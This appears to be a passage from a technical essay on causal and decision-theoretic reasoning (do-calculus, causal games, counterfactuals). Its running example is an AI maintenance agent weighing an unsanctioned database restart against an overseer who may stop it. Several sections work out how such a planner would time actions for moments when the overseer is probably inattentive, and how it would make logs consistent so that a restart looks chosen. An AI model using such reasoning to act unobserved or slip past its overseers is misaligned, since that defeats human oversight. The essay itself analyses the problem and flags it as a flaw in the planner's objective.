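If nobody had diagnosed the agents, the three rules could not remove the do-operator from the question of how a restart affects the payoff. Pearl reports that proofs from 2006 showed the rules to be complete, which means that no other method could answer the question from the records and the graph alone. A planner whose tables were written by hand can still carry out the surgery, but one that learned its tables needs diagnoses, experiments or further assumptions.

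The rule against adjusting for effects of the action matters here because the stop is one of those effects. A planner that adjusted for both the agent's condition and the stop would weight the records by how often stops happen on ordinary days, which is 0.6 × 0.0198, or about 1.2%. It would then score the restart at 9.8 − 20 × 0.012 ≈ 9.56. This score is wrong because it changes the action but keeps the overseer's reaction at its everyday level, as if the overseer couldn't see what the agent did.

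### The two places where the policy appears

The truncated factorisation gave the right answer of −2.2 because it left the rule for the stop unchanged. In that rule, the overseer calculates 0.505 from the same restart rates that make up the row for the action. The agent's policy therefore appears in the model twice, as the mechanism that produces the action and as part of the overseer's model of the agent. Surgery should replace the mechanism and leave the overseer's model unchanged.

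MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised graphs, in which every variable has an extra parent that determines its probability table. For a decision, this parent is the agent's policy. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, a predictor that has been right 99% of the time puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone. Arrows lead from the policy to both the decision and the predictor's rule for making predictions. Intervening on the decision cuts the arrow from the policy to the decision but leaves the arrow to the predictor's rule, so the decision gives no information about the prediction.

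Unlike this predictor, an overseer acts after the agent does, so whether it stops the agent depends on both the policy and the action. When the planner sets the action to B, the overseer sees B and interprets it using the unedited policy.

Whether a program gets this right can depend on the order of two steps. Suppose the planner first computes and stores what the overseer would believe after each action (0.505 after a restart, 0.010 after a report). It then cuts the arrow into the action, sets the action to B and runs the model forward. The simulated overseer uses the stored belief and stops the agent if attentive. B therefore scores −2.2, and the planner files the report, which scores 6.

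Now suppose the simulated overseer computes the belief when it is needed, by querying the same graph the planner has just edited. In that graph the action is B with probability 1 whatever the agent's condition:

P(malfunction | B) = (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.02

After the edit, a restart is equally likely whether or not the agent is malfunctioning, where before it was fifty times as likely from a malfunctioning agent. The overseer's belief that the agent is malfunctioning therefore stays below the threshold of 0.2, nobody stops the agent, B scores 9.8, and the planner restarts the database. The program contains no step that informs the simulated overseer of the intervention, but because the overseer reasons with the edited graph, they behave like someone who knows of it.

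Philip Dawid's approach to causality marks the difference by adding a variable to the model, the regime indicator, which is set to an action when someone imposes that action from outside and is idle otherwise. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) restates the do-calculus as ordinary statements about which variables are independent under which regime. In the maintenance example, the real overseer sees the action but not the indicator. The probability of a malfunction after a restart is 0.505 if the indicator is idle and 0.02 if it is set to B.

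Real overseers may suspect that someone else forced the agent to act, and the planner should model any such suspicion. The suspicion would need to be fairly strong to matter here. An overseer would let a restart pass only if they believed that outsiders impose restarts, regardless of the agent's condition, on more than about 3% of occasions.

One could in principle measure the effect of do(B) with an experiment. MacDermott and colleagues describe a trial in which an experimenter finds similar agents facing the same problem, assigns each an action at random and records what it earns. The experimenter must be an outsider, so that nobody who predicts the agents could have foreseen the assignment. If the overseers knew nothing of the trial, the restarts would average −2.2. If the experimenter briefed the overseers beforehand, the restarts would average 9.8. A planner that treats its overseer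 as told therefore predicts 9.8, even though its actual overseer has not been told and the restart would average −2.2.

Surgery artificially treats the action as if an outsider had set it. When the planner really chooses B, the restart comes from the agent's policy, like every other action. Cutting the arrow stops the planner from drawing conclusions about itself, but it doesn't describe how the restart will come about. If the agent regularly restarted databases after such calculations, the overseer's figure of 1% would go out of date. Changing the policy with the overseer's knowledge is a different intervention with different effects.

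### Splitting the action into two halves

Ordinary surgery throws away the row for the action, so nothing in the edited graph shows what the agent would have done if left alone. In 2013 Richardson and Robins, in *Single World Intervention Graphs*, proposed a construction that keeps it. They split the node for the action in two:

1. The random half stands for the action that the agent would naturally have taken. It keeps all the arrows into the original node.
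2. The fixed half stands for the imposed value. It keeps all the arrows out of the original node.

Each variable downstream of the fixed half gets a new label, here stop(B) and payoff(B), to show that it describes what would happen under the imposed restart. No arrow joins the two halves. For the maintenance agent, the condition still has arrows to the natural action and to payoff(B), and the imposed B has arrows to stop(B) and payoff(B). The row for the action is unchanged and serves as the table for the random half.

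The overseer's observation has to attach to the fixed half. If the agent restarts the database, the overseer sees a restart, whatever the agent would otherwise have done. A planner that attached the observation to the random half would simulate an overseer who sees a routine report about 98% of the time while the database goes down. Stops would occur at the everyday rate of 1.2%, and the restart would score about 9.56. The mistake of adjusting for the stop gives the same score, and it also treats the overseer as unable to see the restart.

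The overseer's interpretation has to use the random half of the node. A real overseer doesn't know that the node was split, so on seeing a restart, they assume the agent chose it naturally and apply the table for the natural action. The simulated overseer must therefore observe the imposed action but interpret it with that same table. If it reasoned with the split graph instead, it would learn nothing from the restart and stay at 0.02, because no path in that graph leads from the imposed B back to the agent's condition.

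Keeping the natural action also lets the planner ask a sharper question. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describe it as the value the variable has immediately before the intervention. They assume consistency, which means that imposing the value a variable was going to take anyway changes nothing. The figure of −2.2 then splits into two groups of occasions:

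| What the agent would naturally have done | Share of occasions | Chance of a malfunction | Value of an imposed restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the database | 1.98% | 0.505 | −7.05 |
| File the report | 98.02% | 0.010 | −2.10 |

Conditioning gives the value in the first row. Surgery gives −2.2, the weighted average of the two rows. A planner that can tell it was about to file the report belongs in the second row and should use −2.10. This value differs from −2.2 for the same reason that finding no urge made a difference in the tickle defence.

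The split graph also makes back-door adjustment easier to understand. Pearl's test deletes the arrows out of the action and checks whether the action and the outcome are still connected. Richardson and Robins accept that the test is valid, but object that its graph represents a world where the action has no effect, so it doesn't explain why the formula works when the action does have an effect. In the split graph, the planner checks whether the natural action is independent of payoff(B) given the variables it adjusts for. The planner also doesn't need a separate rule against adjusting for effects of the action. The split graph contains stop(B) instead of the recorded stop, so the recorded stop isn't available to adjust for.

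Dawid's side of the debate considers the extra labels unnecessary. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) argues for a single response variable whose distribution may depend on the regime, instead of a separate potential response for each imposed value. The two approaches give the same prediction for the average result of a restart. The split node is useful to a planner with an overseer because the graph shows separately the two things the overseer's reaction depends on.

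### Actions that the policy never takes

Suppose now that neither sound nor malfunctioning agents ever restart a database, and that the overseer knows this. A planner that conditioned on B would have to divide by zero. Surgery spares it that, since the probability of B is one of the factors it deletes. But the attentive overseer still has to form a belief after seeing a restart:

P(malfunction | B) = (0.02 × 0) / (0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 0) = 0 / 0

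The division by zero now occurs in the overseer's beliefs instead of the planner's. The records don't help either, because back-door adjustment requires the average payoff of restarts by agents in each condition, and no agent has ever restarted a database. Richardson and Robins note that recovering the effect of an intervention from observed data requires assuming positivity, which here means that agents in each condition sometimes restart a database.

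The job-market game of Hammond and colleagues has the same gap. In one of its equilibria, no worker goes to university and the hiring system offers a job to everyone without a degree. Since no graduates ever apply, the system could offer them jobs with any probability q from 0 to 1 and still count as rational. A hard-working worker would expect a payoff of 5q − 1 from going to university, which is between −1 and 4. Not going is worth 5, so the worker can decide without knowing q.

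The maintenance agent's choice does depend on a belief that the model leaves undefined, the probability s that an attentive overseer stops it after a restart. The restart is worth 9.8 − 12s, which ranges from −2.2 to 9.8, and it beats the report when s is below about 0.32.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent will take exactly one of its available actions, so an accurate enough description of the world gives all the others probability zero. An overseer who has the agent's source code and knows its inputs has such a description, and has therefore ruled out every other action the agent considers.

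The difficulty remains when logic replaces probability. Soares and Fallenstein examine a procedure that rates a policy by searching for a proof that a given outcome would follow if the agent adopted it. They apply it to a program that always outputs Low, where Low is worth 1, Med 2 and High 3. The program provably never outputs Med, and in standard logic anything follows from a false assumption. So "if it outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3" is provable, and the procedure may recommend Med as the best policy. This failure does not arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice, because selecting a policy it had proved it would not select would be a contradiction. But an overseer who reasoned about another program by proof alone, and then saw it take an action the overseer had proved impossible, could conclude anything from it.

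The usual fix is to assume that every agent occasionally takes an action it didn't intend. Game theorists call this a trembling hand, and Hammond and colleagues apply the idea to causal games. Bayes' rule works again as long as every action has some positive probability. Soares and Fallenstein accept that adding uncertainty about the agent's action partly fixes conditioning, but they find this solution unsatisfactory.

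The simulated overseer's response depends on the ratio of the error rates and hardly at all on their size. If sound and malfunctioning agents both slip into a restart once in a million occasions, a restart is no evidence of malfunction. The overseer assumes it was an accident, keeps its probability of malfunction at 0.02 and doesn't intervene, so the planner scores B at 9.8. Equal error rates look like a neutral repair, but they produce the same score as treating the overseer as told. The overseer becomes suspicious enough to stop the agent only if malfunctioning agents slip more than about 12 times as often as sound ones. Letting the rates shrink towards zero doesn't determine the response, since their ratio can approach any value.

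The same goes for the job market. If half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and both kinds stray into university equally often, the best hiring policy is to hire every graduate. If lazy workers stray into university more than twice as often as hard-working ones, the best policy is to turn graduates away.

The other repair is to give the overseer more hypotheses, such as that someone tampered with the agent, a hardware fault flipped its output, or the overseer's copy of the source code is out of date. If tampering is the only hypothesis that allows a restart, seeing one raises the probability of tampering to 1, even from a prior of one in a million. That certainty is a stronger reaction than the 0.505 in the original example, and it might lead to an investigation that leaves the agent worse off by more than 20.

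A working agent would restart the database if it noticed that the database was about to corrupt its files, so the restart may have a good explanation. If the overseer thinks such emergencies occur one time in 1,000 and tampering one time in 10,000, and that each leads to a restart, then the probability of tampering given a restart is about 9%. An overseer who applied the same 20% threshold to tampering would not intervene.

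| Repair | What the simulated overseer believes after a restart | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and malfunctioning agents slip equally often | malfunction 0.02, probably an accident | 9.8 |
| Malfunctioning agents slip 50 times as often | malfunction 0.505 | −2.2 |
| Tampering is the only possible explanation | tampering 1 | −2.2 or worse |
| Emergencies ten times as common as tampering | tampering 0.09, probably an emergency | 9.8 |

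The do-calculus doesn't determine which row is right. Each row is a claim about how the overseer interprets surprises, and the planner needs evidence for it, such as how overseers have reacted to odd behaviour in other systems. Equal error rates are the easiest to program but probably the least realistic, since an engineer who sees a machine do something new seldom assumes that faulty and working machines were equally likely to do it.

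Once the simulated overseer can suspect tampering, where the planner cuts the graph also matters. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent's action arises from many transistors and is not a basic object in the world, so it is not obvious how to draw a graph in which the action is a single node. Their example is an agent that may overheat. Some of its actions take more computation than others, and a model that omits the transistors can miss the side effects.

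Before a real restart, the agent might check the database's status, request a password and write its plan to a log. If the planner sets only the restart and leaves the log as it would be on a day when the agent files a report, the simulated overseer sees a restart that the agent apparently never decided on. An overseer who is alert to tampering would see that as a break-in, so the simulated human becomes more alarmed than the real one would be. The planner has to set the log entries and the password request along with the restart, so that everything the overseer can see fits an agent that chose to do it.

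## Announced and unannounced changes: what the other agents know

Cutting the arrow into the action gives the restart a value of −2.2 if the simulated overseer keeps the old model of the agent, and 9.8 if it reasons from the edited graph. Both values are correct, but the second applies when the overseer learned of the change before deciding how to respond to restarts, and the first when it did not. Causal games add a way to record this difference, which ordinary causal graphs lack.

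### Decision rules as variables

A causal game is a causal graph in which some variables are decisions belonging to particular agents and others are the agents' payoffs. A decision has no probability table until its agent chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action given each possible observation. When each agent makes only one decision, as here, the decision rule is the agent's whole policy.

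Hammond and colleagues then mechanise the game by giving each variable's table its own node, as MacDermott and colleagues do, and drawing arrows between these nodes. In their job market, the firm's best hiring rule depends on which workers go to university, and a worker's best rule for deciding whether to go depends on the hiring rule. Arrows therefore run both ways between the two rules, which an ordinary causal graph doesn't allow.

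Because of this loop, you can't work out the rules one at a time. Hammond and colleagues instead specify what counts as a rational response to the other rules, usually the response with the highest expected payoff. They accept any combination in which every rule is a rational response to the rest. In the job market, these combinations are the game's Nash equilibria. There can be several equilibria, so the answer to a causal question is a set containing the value under each one.

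The maintenance example can take the same form. The overseer's model of the agent, which was previously part of the rule for the stop, becomes an arrow from the agent's decision rule to the overseer's.

A post-policy intervention is a change made after all the agents have chosen their policies, without the agents knowing. To find its effect, you solve the game and then make the change. Agents learn of a pre-policy intervention before they choose, so you make the change first and then solve the game. Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds differ in what the agents know when they choose, not in the order of play, despite their names.

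### The worker sent to university

Suppose half the workers in the job market are hard-working and half are lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working one, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. The game has three kinds of equilibrium.

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and a graduate with any probability q | 5 |
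| Half of the hard-working, none of the lazy | Every graduate, and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody | Every graduate, and a non-graduate with any probability up to 0.6 | 3.5 |

Now suppose someone forces a worker to attend without the firm's knowledge. Attending costs 1.5 on average, and the firm applies the hiring rule it already had. If it hires every graduate, the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the equilibrium where nobody normally attends, the worker gets 5q − 1.5, where q is the probability that the firm hires a graduate. This can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

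Observing a worker at university and forcing one to attend lead to different predictions. In the second equilibrium, only hard-working people choose to attend, so a worker seen there has an expected payoff of 4. A worker forced to attend may be lazy, so the expected payoff is only 3.5.

Hammond and colleagues' example of a change the firm knows about is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random, so a degree is no longer evidence of temperament. Hiring a random worker is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 to the firm and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so the firm hires everybody. The worker's average payoff is 5 − ½ × 1.5 = 4.25.

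This comparison varies both the change itself and whether the firm knows about it, but we can calculate the missing cases from the same payoffs. If the firm didn't know about the lottery, the worker would average between 1.75 and 4.25, depending on the equilibrium. If the firm knew that attendance was compulsory, it would hire every graduate, and the worker would get 3.5. For both changes, telling the firm gives the worker the best result in the range.

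The lottery also shows why intervening on a policy differs from observing one. No equilibrium has workers attending at random half the time, so conditioning on that policy gives no answer. Intervening on it does give an answer, because we only need to work out how the firm responds to the new policy, not why workers would have adopted it.

### The restart, announced and unannounced

Suppose the company tells the overseer beforehand that the agent will restart the database whatever its condition. Seeing a restart then gives the overseer no reason to stop the agent, so the restart is worth 9.8. A planner that assumes the overseer has been told, when the overseer has not, is therefore applying a correct pre-policy calculation to a post-policy question.

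Even after an announcement, the figure of 9.8 is right only if the overseer does nothing else in response. An overseer with advance notice might demand a diagnostic, insist on a backup or take away the agent's password. If such precautions reduce that figure by more than 3.8, the report is the better action again. A planner that models the announcement only as a change in how the overseer interprets restarts will not account for these precautions.

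Some overseers can't respond to an announcement. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as something that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition. If someone converts the heater to a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching it as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Likewise, if a monitoring script stops the agent after most restarts, telling the script's owners about a planned restart makes no difference to the agent until they rewrite the script.

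### Changes that only some people know about

Hammond and colleagues' two kinds of intervention are visible either to everybody or to nobody. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each agent know about any subset of the changes. They build every intervention from four basic operations:

- replacing the table of a variable in the game, which includes the ordinary do-operator;
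- replacing the mechanism behind a variable, such as an agent's way of choosing its decision rule;
- adding a variable;
- removing a variable.

They prove that each operation is a valid intervention and that the operations can be combined to produce any other intervention. The second proof is by brute force, since one can always add every variable of the new game, remove every variable of the old one, and then attach the new rules for choosing policies.

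Mishra and colleagues handle partial knowledge by sorting the operations into stages. Each agent fixes its policy at the stage where the game matches that agent's beliefs about it. Later stages can undo earlier ones, so an agent may plan for a change that never takes effect.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob serve one year each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Someone then tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while Bob sees only mutual defection. If Alice tosses a coin to choose between cooperating and defecting, the pair's total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5 on average, despite the more generous offer. The outcome is the same whether the offer was real or a lie, because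 Bob defects either way.

The maintenance agent may face the same situation if the company tells the day shift about a planned restart but forgets the night shift. Let t be the probability that the overseer on duty has been told. If the others don't know that planned restarts happen, the restart is worth 9.8t − 2.2(1 − t), which exceeds 6 only if t is above about 0.68. A planner that can only treat the overseer as "told" or "not told" can't represent this case.

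Mishra and colleagues also show that changing a single action can have side effects on how policies depend on each other. If someone forces every worker to attend university, the worker's usual policy no longer matters to the firm's best hiring rule. They recommend using this in design to make one agent's policy independent of another's without dictating either. In a planner that works out the overseer's response only after cutting the arrow into the action, the same side effect makes the planner wrongly assume the overseer has been told about the change.

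### Commitment

An agent can sometimes gain by fixing its policy in advance and letting others see it. Mishra and colleagues treat this as an intervention on the agent's decision rule. They use an example from Letchford and Conitzer in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
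| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top earns the leader 1 more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects top and plays left, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader visibly commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3.

The leader does even better by committing to a random mix of top and bottom. With an even mix, the follower still prefers right, and the leader averages 3.5. The best commitment is to play top two-thirds of the time, which gives the leader an average of about 3.67. The follower is then indifferent, and the calculation assumes that they choose right.

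These gains all depend on the follower knowing about the commitment. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still plays left, and the leader gets 1. (The paper's text gives 2 here, but its own payoffs imply 1.) A planner that wrongly assumed the follower knew would expect bottom to earn 3, so it would switch from top to bottom, and its payoff would fall from 2 to 1.

### An overseer who has tested a copy

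An overseer can also know the agent's policy in advance without any announcement. Suppose the maintenance agent is a deterministic program that everyone knows to be sound. Before putting it to work, the overseer runs an identical copy on the same inputs. If the copy files a report, the agent passes the test and nobody watches it after that. If the copy restarts the database, the overseer keeps the agent off the servers and the agent earns nothing.

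The agent is now at work, so its planner knows that the copy passed. The planner sets the action to B by surgery, which leaves everything upstream of the action unchanged, including the test result. Nobody is watching, so the restart scores 10 and the report scores 6, and the planner chooses the restart.

But the copy ran the same program on the same inputs. If the program chooses a restart now, the copy chose one in the test, and the agent never went to work. A program that plans this way earns 0, while one that files the report earns 6. The planner's model contained two identical runs with different results, which can't happen. If an overseer were still watching, the simulated overseer would see this contradiction and might well suspect tampering, although the real overseer would see no contradiction.

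Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program that reasons causally assigns some fixed probability p to the other program cooperating. It then values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so it defects whatever p is. The other program does the same, and both get 1 instead of 2.

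The match doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If they cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect otherwise, cooperating is worth 1.8 to the agent and defecting 1.2. An even weaker match is enough in the maintenance test. If the copy matches the agent with probability m, a program that restarts databases earns 10(1 − m) on average and one that files reports earns 6m, so filing reports is better when m is above 0.625.

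### The causal theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists answer that the test is over, so nothing the agent does now can change its result. Whatever the copy did, an agent already at work earns 4 more by restarting the database. Soares and Fallenstein reject this reasoning, but they report that many decision theorists accept it even for an agent facing a perfect copy of itself.

A causal theorist can add that it would have been better to be a different program. Soares and Fallenstein agree in part. If an engineer could reprogram the agent after the copying but before it acts, the engineer should make it defect. Before the copying, causal theory rightly recommends changing the program so that it cooperates.

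*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. Before choosing between the boxes, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both. A causal agent signs only if the prediction hasn't been made yet, because only then can the contract influence the prediction. Likewise, a causal maintenance agent would commit to filing reports if the test were still ahead, but would see no reason to commit once the test was over.

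The objection is that the advice depends on which version of the agent's code is used to predict its behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent that can rewrite itself will prepare for predictions based on its future code, but not for predictions based on its original code. If an overseer has saved an early copy and is about to test it, the causal agent regards the copy's behaviour as outside its control, even though the copy will consider the same rewrite for the same reasons.

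The disagreement is partly about what the planner is for. The causal theorist's figure of 10 is defensible if the planner is only meant to find the best action for an agent already at work. But it is the wrong figure for engineers choosing which planning program to install in an agent that overseers will test, because no program that acts on it will pass.

### Intervening on the action, the policy or the program

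MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by which node the agent sets and whether it conditions on what it has observed. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that sets its decision takes both boxes, but an agent that sets its decision rule takes only one, because the predictor's rule depends on the agent's.

The same holds when both boxes are transparent, but only if the agent also ignores what it sees. The predictor now puts in the million if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing the million. An agent that updates on seeing the money takes both boxes, so it usually finds the second one empty and averages about $11,000. An agent that chooses its decision rule as if it hadn't looked averages $990,010. The tested maintenance agent is in the same position, since being at work is its evidence that the copy passed.

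*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* is compatible with this result, although it proves that a causal agent makes the same predictions whether it intervenes on its next action or on its whole future policy. It defines an intervention on the policy as setting each future action in turn, and nothing in its model responds to the policy itself, whereas the predictor in MacDermott and colleagues' graph does. For a causal planner, setting the policy therefore differs from setting the action if someone in the model responds to the policy, such as an overseer who has heard an announcement or tested a copy.

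For evidential agents, it matters whether they condition on a whole policy or only on the next action, even when nobody else knows the policy. In another example from the same paper, a parasite makes its hosts fond of kittens, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. An agent that conditions only on its next action goes to the doctor, but one that conditions on its whole policy skips the visit because it counts its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that it is healthy.

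MacDermott and colleagues point out that when an agent has an identical copy, setting the agent's policy can mean two things. It can mean changing this one agent's source code, which leaves its twin as it was, or changing what the code does wherever it runs. They call the first notion of causality physical and the second logical.

| What the planner sets to "restart" | Result of the copy's test | Score of the restart |
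|---|---|---|
| This action | Passed | 10 |
| The policy of this agent alone | Passed | 10 |
| The program that the agent and the copy both run | Failed | 0 |

Only the last row keeps the connection between the agent and the copy, but it is the hardest to compute in general. MacDermott and colleagues say nobody yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could learn the effects of logical interventions from observation and experiment. Soares and Fallenstein report that no satisfactory formal account exists.

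The maintenance case is easier than the general one because the agent and the copy came from one file. The planner can include that file in an ordinary causal graph and ask what would have happened if it had contained a program that restarts databases. An engineer could run the experiment by editing the file before copying it. This approach doesn't work if the overseer tested a similar program that another team wrote independently, because the two programs don't come from a common file.

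MacDermott and colleagues also suggest a substitute for logical interventions, in which the planner conditions on its policy but not on what it has observed since. This requires only records of how agents with each policy fared, and those records would show that programs that restart databases don't pass the test. The researchers think this method differs from logical interventions only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

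### When restarting becomes a habit

The figure of −2.2 is reasonable for a single restart, but it goes out of date if the planner restarts databases regularly and overseers notice.

Kenton and colleagues use repeated trials to explain the difference between the two kinds of intervention. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a strip of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it heads for only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and a mouse that has learned to head right gets it in 70% of trials. If someone reverses the odds for a single trial, the mouse still heads right, and its chance of getting the cheese falls to 30%. If the odds are reversed in every trial, the mouse learns to head left, and its chance returns to 70%. The single reversal is a post-policy intervention, and the permanent one has the effect of a pre-policy intervention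 once the mouse has adapted.

When the agent's behaviour changes permanently, an overseer is in the mouse's position. The overseer's model of the agent depends on what the planner is about to recommend, so the planner can't take that model from old records. A consistent answer needs a policy for the agent and a rule for the overseer that fit each other, the kind of equilibrium poker programs search for.

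Suppose sound agents follow the planner's advice, malfunctioning agents still restart databases half the time, and overseers eventually learn the true rates. The maintenance example then has two equilibria in which the planner always gives the same advice.

| Sound agents restart | Belief in a malfunction after a restart | Belief in a malfunction after a report | Value of a restart | Value of a report |
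|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.010 | −2.2 | 6 |
| Always | 0.010 | 1 | 9.8 | −6 |

In the first row, only malfunctioning agents restart databases, so overseers stop any agent that does, and sound agents have good reason to file reports. In the second, only malfunctioning agents file reports, so overseers stop any agent that files one, and sound agents have good reason to restart. If overseers will act at random when their belief is exactly 20%, there is also a third equilibrium, in which sound agents restart about 4% of the time, attentive overseers stop about a third of restarts, and both actions are worth 6.

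A planner can make a mistaken score correct by repeatedly acting on it. Suppose it wrongly assumes the overseer has been told of the change, so it scores restarting the database at 9.8 and restarts it every time. At first, attentive overseers stop it, and its restarts average −2.2. But if they investigate and keep finding that the agents are working properly, they will come to expect restarts and stop intervening, and a restart will then be worth 9.8. A planner that correctly scores the first restart at −2.2 never restarts, so overseers see restarts only from malfunctioning agents and become even more suspicious.

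The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the planner is in. When there are several, Hammond and colleagues suggest that the planner can ask what holds in all of them, compute the best and worst cases, or assign each one a probability. With the two equilibria in the table, both the best case (9.8 against 6) and the worst case (−2.2 against −6) favour the restart, yet restarting is a mistake if the overseers currently expect reports. Probabilities help only if they reflect something about the overseers. The algorithm of Mishra and colleagues picks an equilibrium uniformly at random, which here would give the restart an average value of 3.8 and the report 0. If the planner has records of how overseers have reacted lately, those are much better evidence of which equilibrium it is in.

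Announcing a change can also determine which equilibrium the agents reach. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that can cook alone or help a person take out the rubbish. If the robot cooks and the person pays for outside help, each gets a payoff of 1. If they take out the rubbish together, each gets 2. Both arrangements are equilibria, meaning neither party gains by changing course alone. Committing the robot to helping, and letting the person see this in advance, leads the person to choose the better arrangement.

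The company could do the same by announcing that sound agents will restart databases from now on. This would work only if overseers believed the announcement and the announced rate were above the threshold of about 4%. Attentive overseers would stop every restart just below that rate and none just above it. Liu and colleagues note similar jumps in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who becomes slightly less likely to choose rock gives the opponent reason to stop playing paper altogether.

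The restart rate that is best for the agent may not be best for the overseer. If sound agents restarted databases exactly half the time, every restart would go through, but malfunctioning agents would behave just like sound ones, so the overseer would never catch them.

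## Twin networks: changing the action while keeping what is known about the human

A planner may also evaluate a past action it didn't take. Suppose the maintenance agent filed its report this morning, the overseer acknowledged it within a minute, and the agent now considers whether a restart would have gone better. Surgery alone gives the restart a value of −2.2, an average over attentive and inattentive overseers. But the quick reply suggests that the overseer was attentive this morning, which the answer should take into account.

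A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened under another action, given what did happen. Hammond and colleagues describe answering one as conditioning followed by intervening. They add that the planner needs the deterministic relationships underlying the probability tables, as well as the causal graph and the tables themselves.

### Background noise and the three steps

A structural causal model replaces each probability table with a function. The function takes the node's parents and a background variable, called noise, that stands for everything the graph leaves out. All the chance in the model comes from the noise, so once the noise has a value, everything else follows. For the maintenance agent, let each U be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1:

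- The agent is malfunctioning if U₁ is below 0.02.
- The agent restarts the database if U₂ is below 0.01 (when sound) or 0.5 (when malfunctioning).
- The overseer is attentive if U₃ is below 0.6.
- The overseer acknowledges a report quickly if U₄ is below 0.9 (when attentive) or 0.15 (when not, perhaps because a mail program replies for them).

The stop and the payoff need no noise of their own, since their parents already determine them.

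Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, give a procedure with three steps, which Pearl later named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Use what happened to update the probabilities of the noise.
2. Replace the function for the action with the hypothetical value.
3. Run the edited model forward with the updated noise.

A firing squad illustrates the difference between changing an action and conditioning on it. Bob and the other riflemen fire if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if they do. Bob fired and the prisoner died. Would the prisoner have lived if Bob had not fired? Bob's shot shows that the captain gave the signal. Changing only Bob's action leaves that signal in place, so the other riflemen still shoot and the prisoner still dies. Someone who conditioned on Bob not firing would infer that the captain never signalled, and would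 wrongly conclude that the prisoner lived.

The answer can also depend on which accident was more likely. Suppose the captain signalled a release and the prisoner died anyway. Either Bob fired out of nervousness, in which case holding his fire would have saved the prisoner, or the prisoner died of fright, in which case it would not have.

### The quick reply and the slow one

The overseer's reply to the report says something about U₃, the noise behind attention. After a quick reply, Bayes' rule gives

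P(attentive | quick reply) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9

The planner now sets the action to B and keeps the probability that the overseer was paying attention at 0.9. An attentive overseer who saw a restart would have stopped the agent, which carries a penalty of 20.

| Reply to the report | How often | Chance that the overseer was attentive | What a restart would have earned |
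|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.6 | 0.9 | 9.8 − 18 = −8.2 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.15 | 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 |

These figures use the same malfunction probability, 0.02, as the earlier ones so that they can be compared. Strictly, the first step should also count the report as weak evidence that the agent is sound, which would lower that probability to 0.010 and raise both scores by about 0.1.

Weighting the two scores by how often each reply occurs gives 0.6 × (−8.2) + 0.4 × 6.8 = −2.2, the same value as plain surgery. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, prove that counterfactual predictions, averaged over everything that might have been observed, equal the ordinary prediction for the intervention. Taking the reply into account therefore helps distinguish the occasions when a restart is better from those when it is worse, but doesn't change the average.

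After a slow reply, the restart would have earned more than the report, which earned 6. The planner models the overseer correctly here. The simulated overseer would be as suspicious of a restart as the real one, but probably wasn't looking. The restart earns more whenever the chance that the overseer is paying attention is below 0.19, so a planner with a good model of its overseer can learn when to act unobserved. If attention lasts from one task to the next, a planner that restarts the database only after slow replies averages 6.32 instead of 6, and the whole gain comes from choosing moments when the overseer is unlikely to intervene. A malfunctioning agent running the same planner would choose the same moments. Better causal reasoning doesn't fix this, because the prediction is already correct and the problem is the planner's objective.

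### One graph with two branches

The three steps are simple to state but can take a lot of computation, as Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021) explain in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*. Noise variables start out independent, but observing their joint effects usually makes them dependent. After a quick reply, for example, either the overseer was attentive or the mail program happened to answer, so learning about U₃ changes the probabilities for U₄. A program that carries out the three steps as written therefore has to store the joint distribution of all the noise variables.

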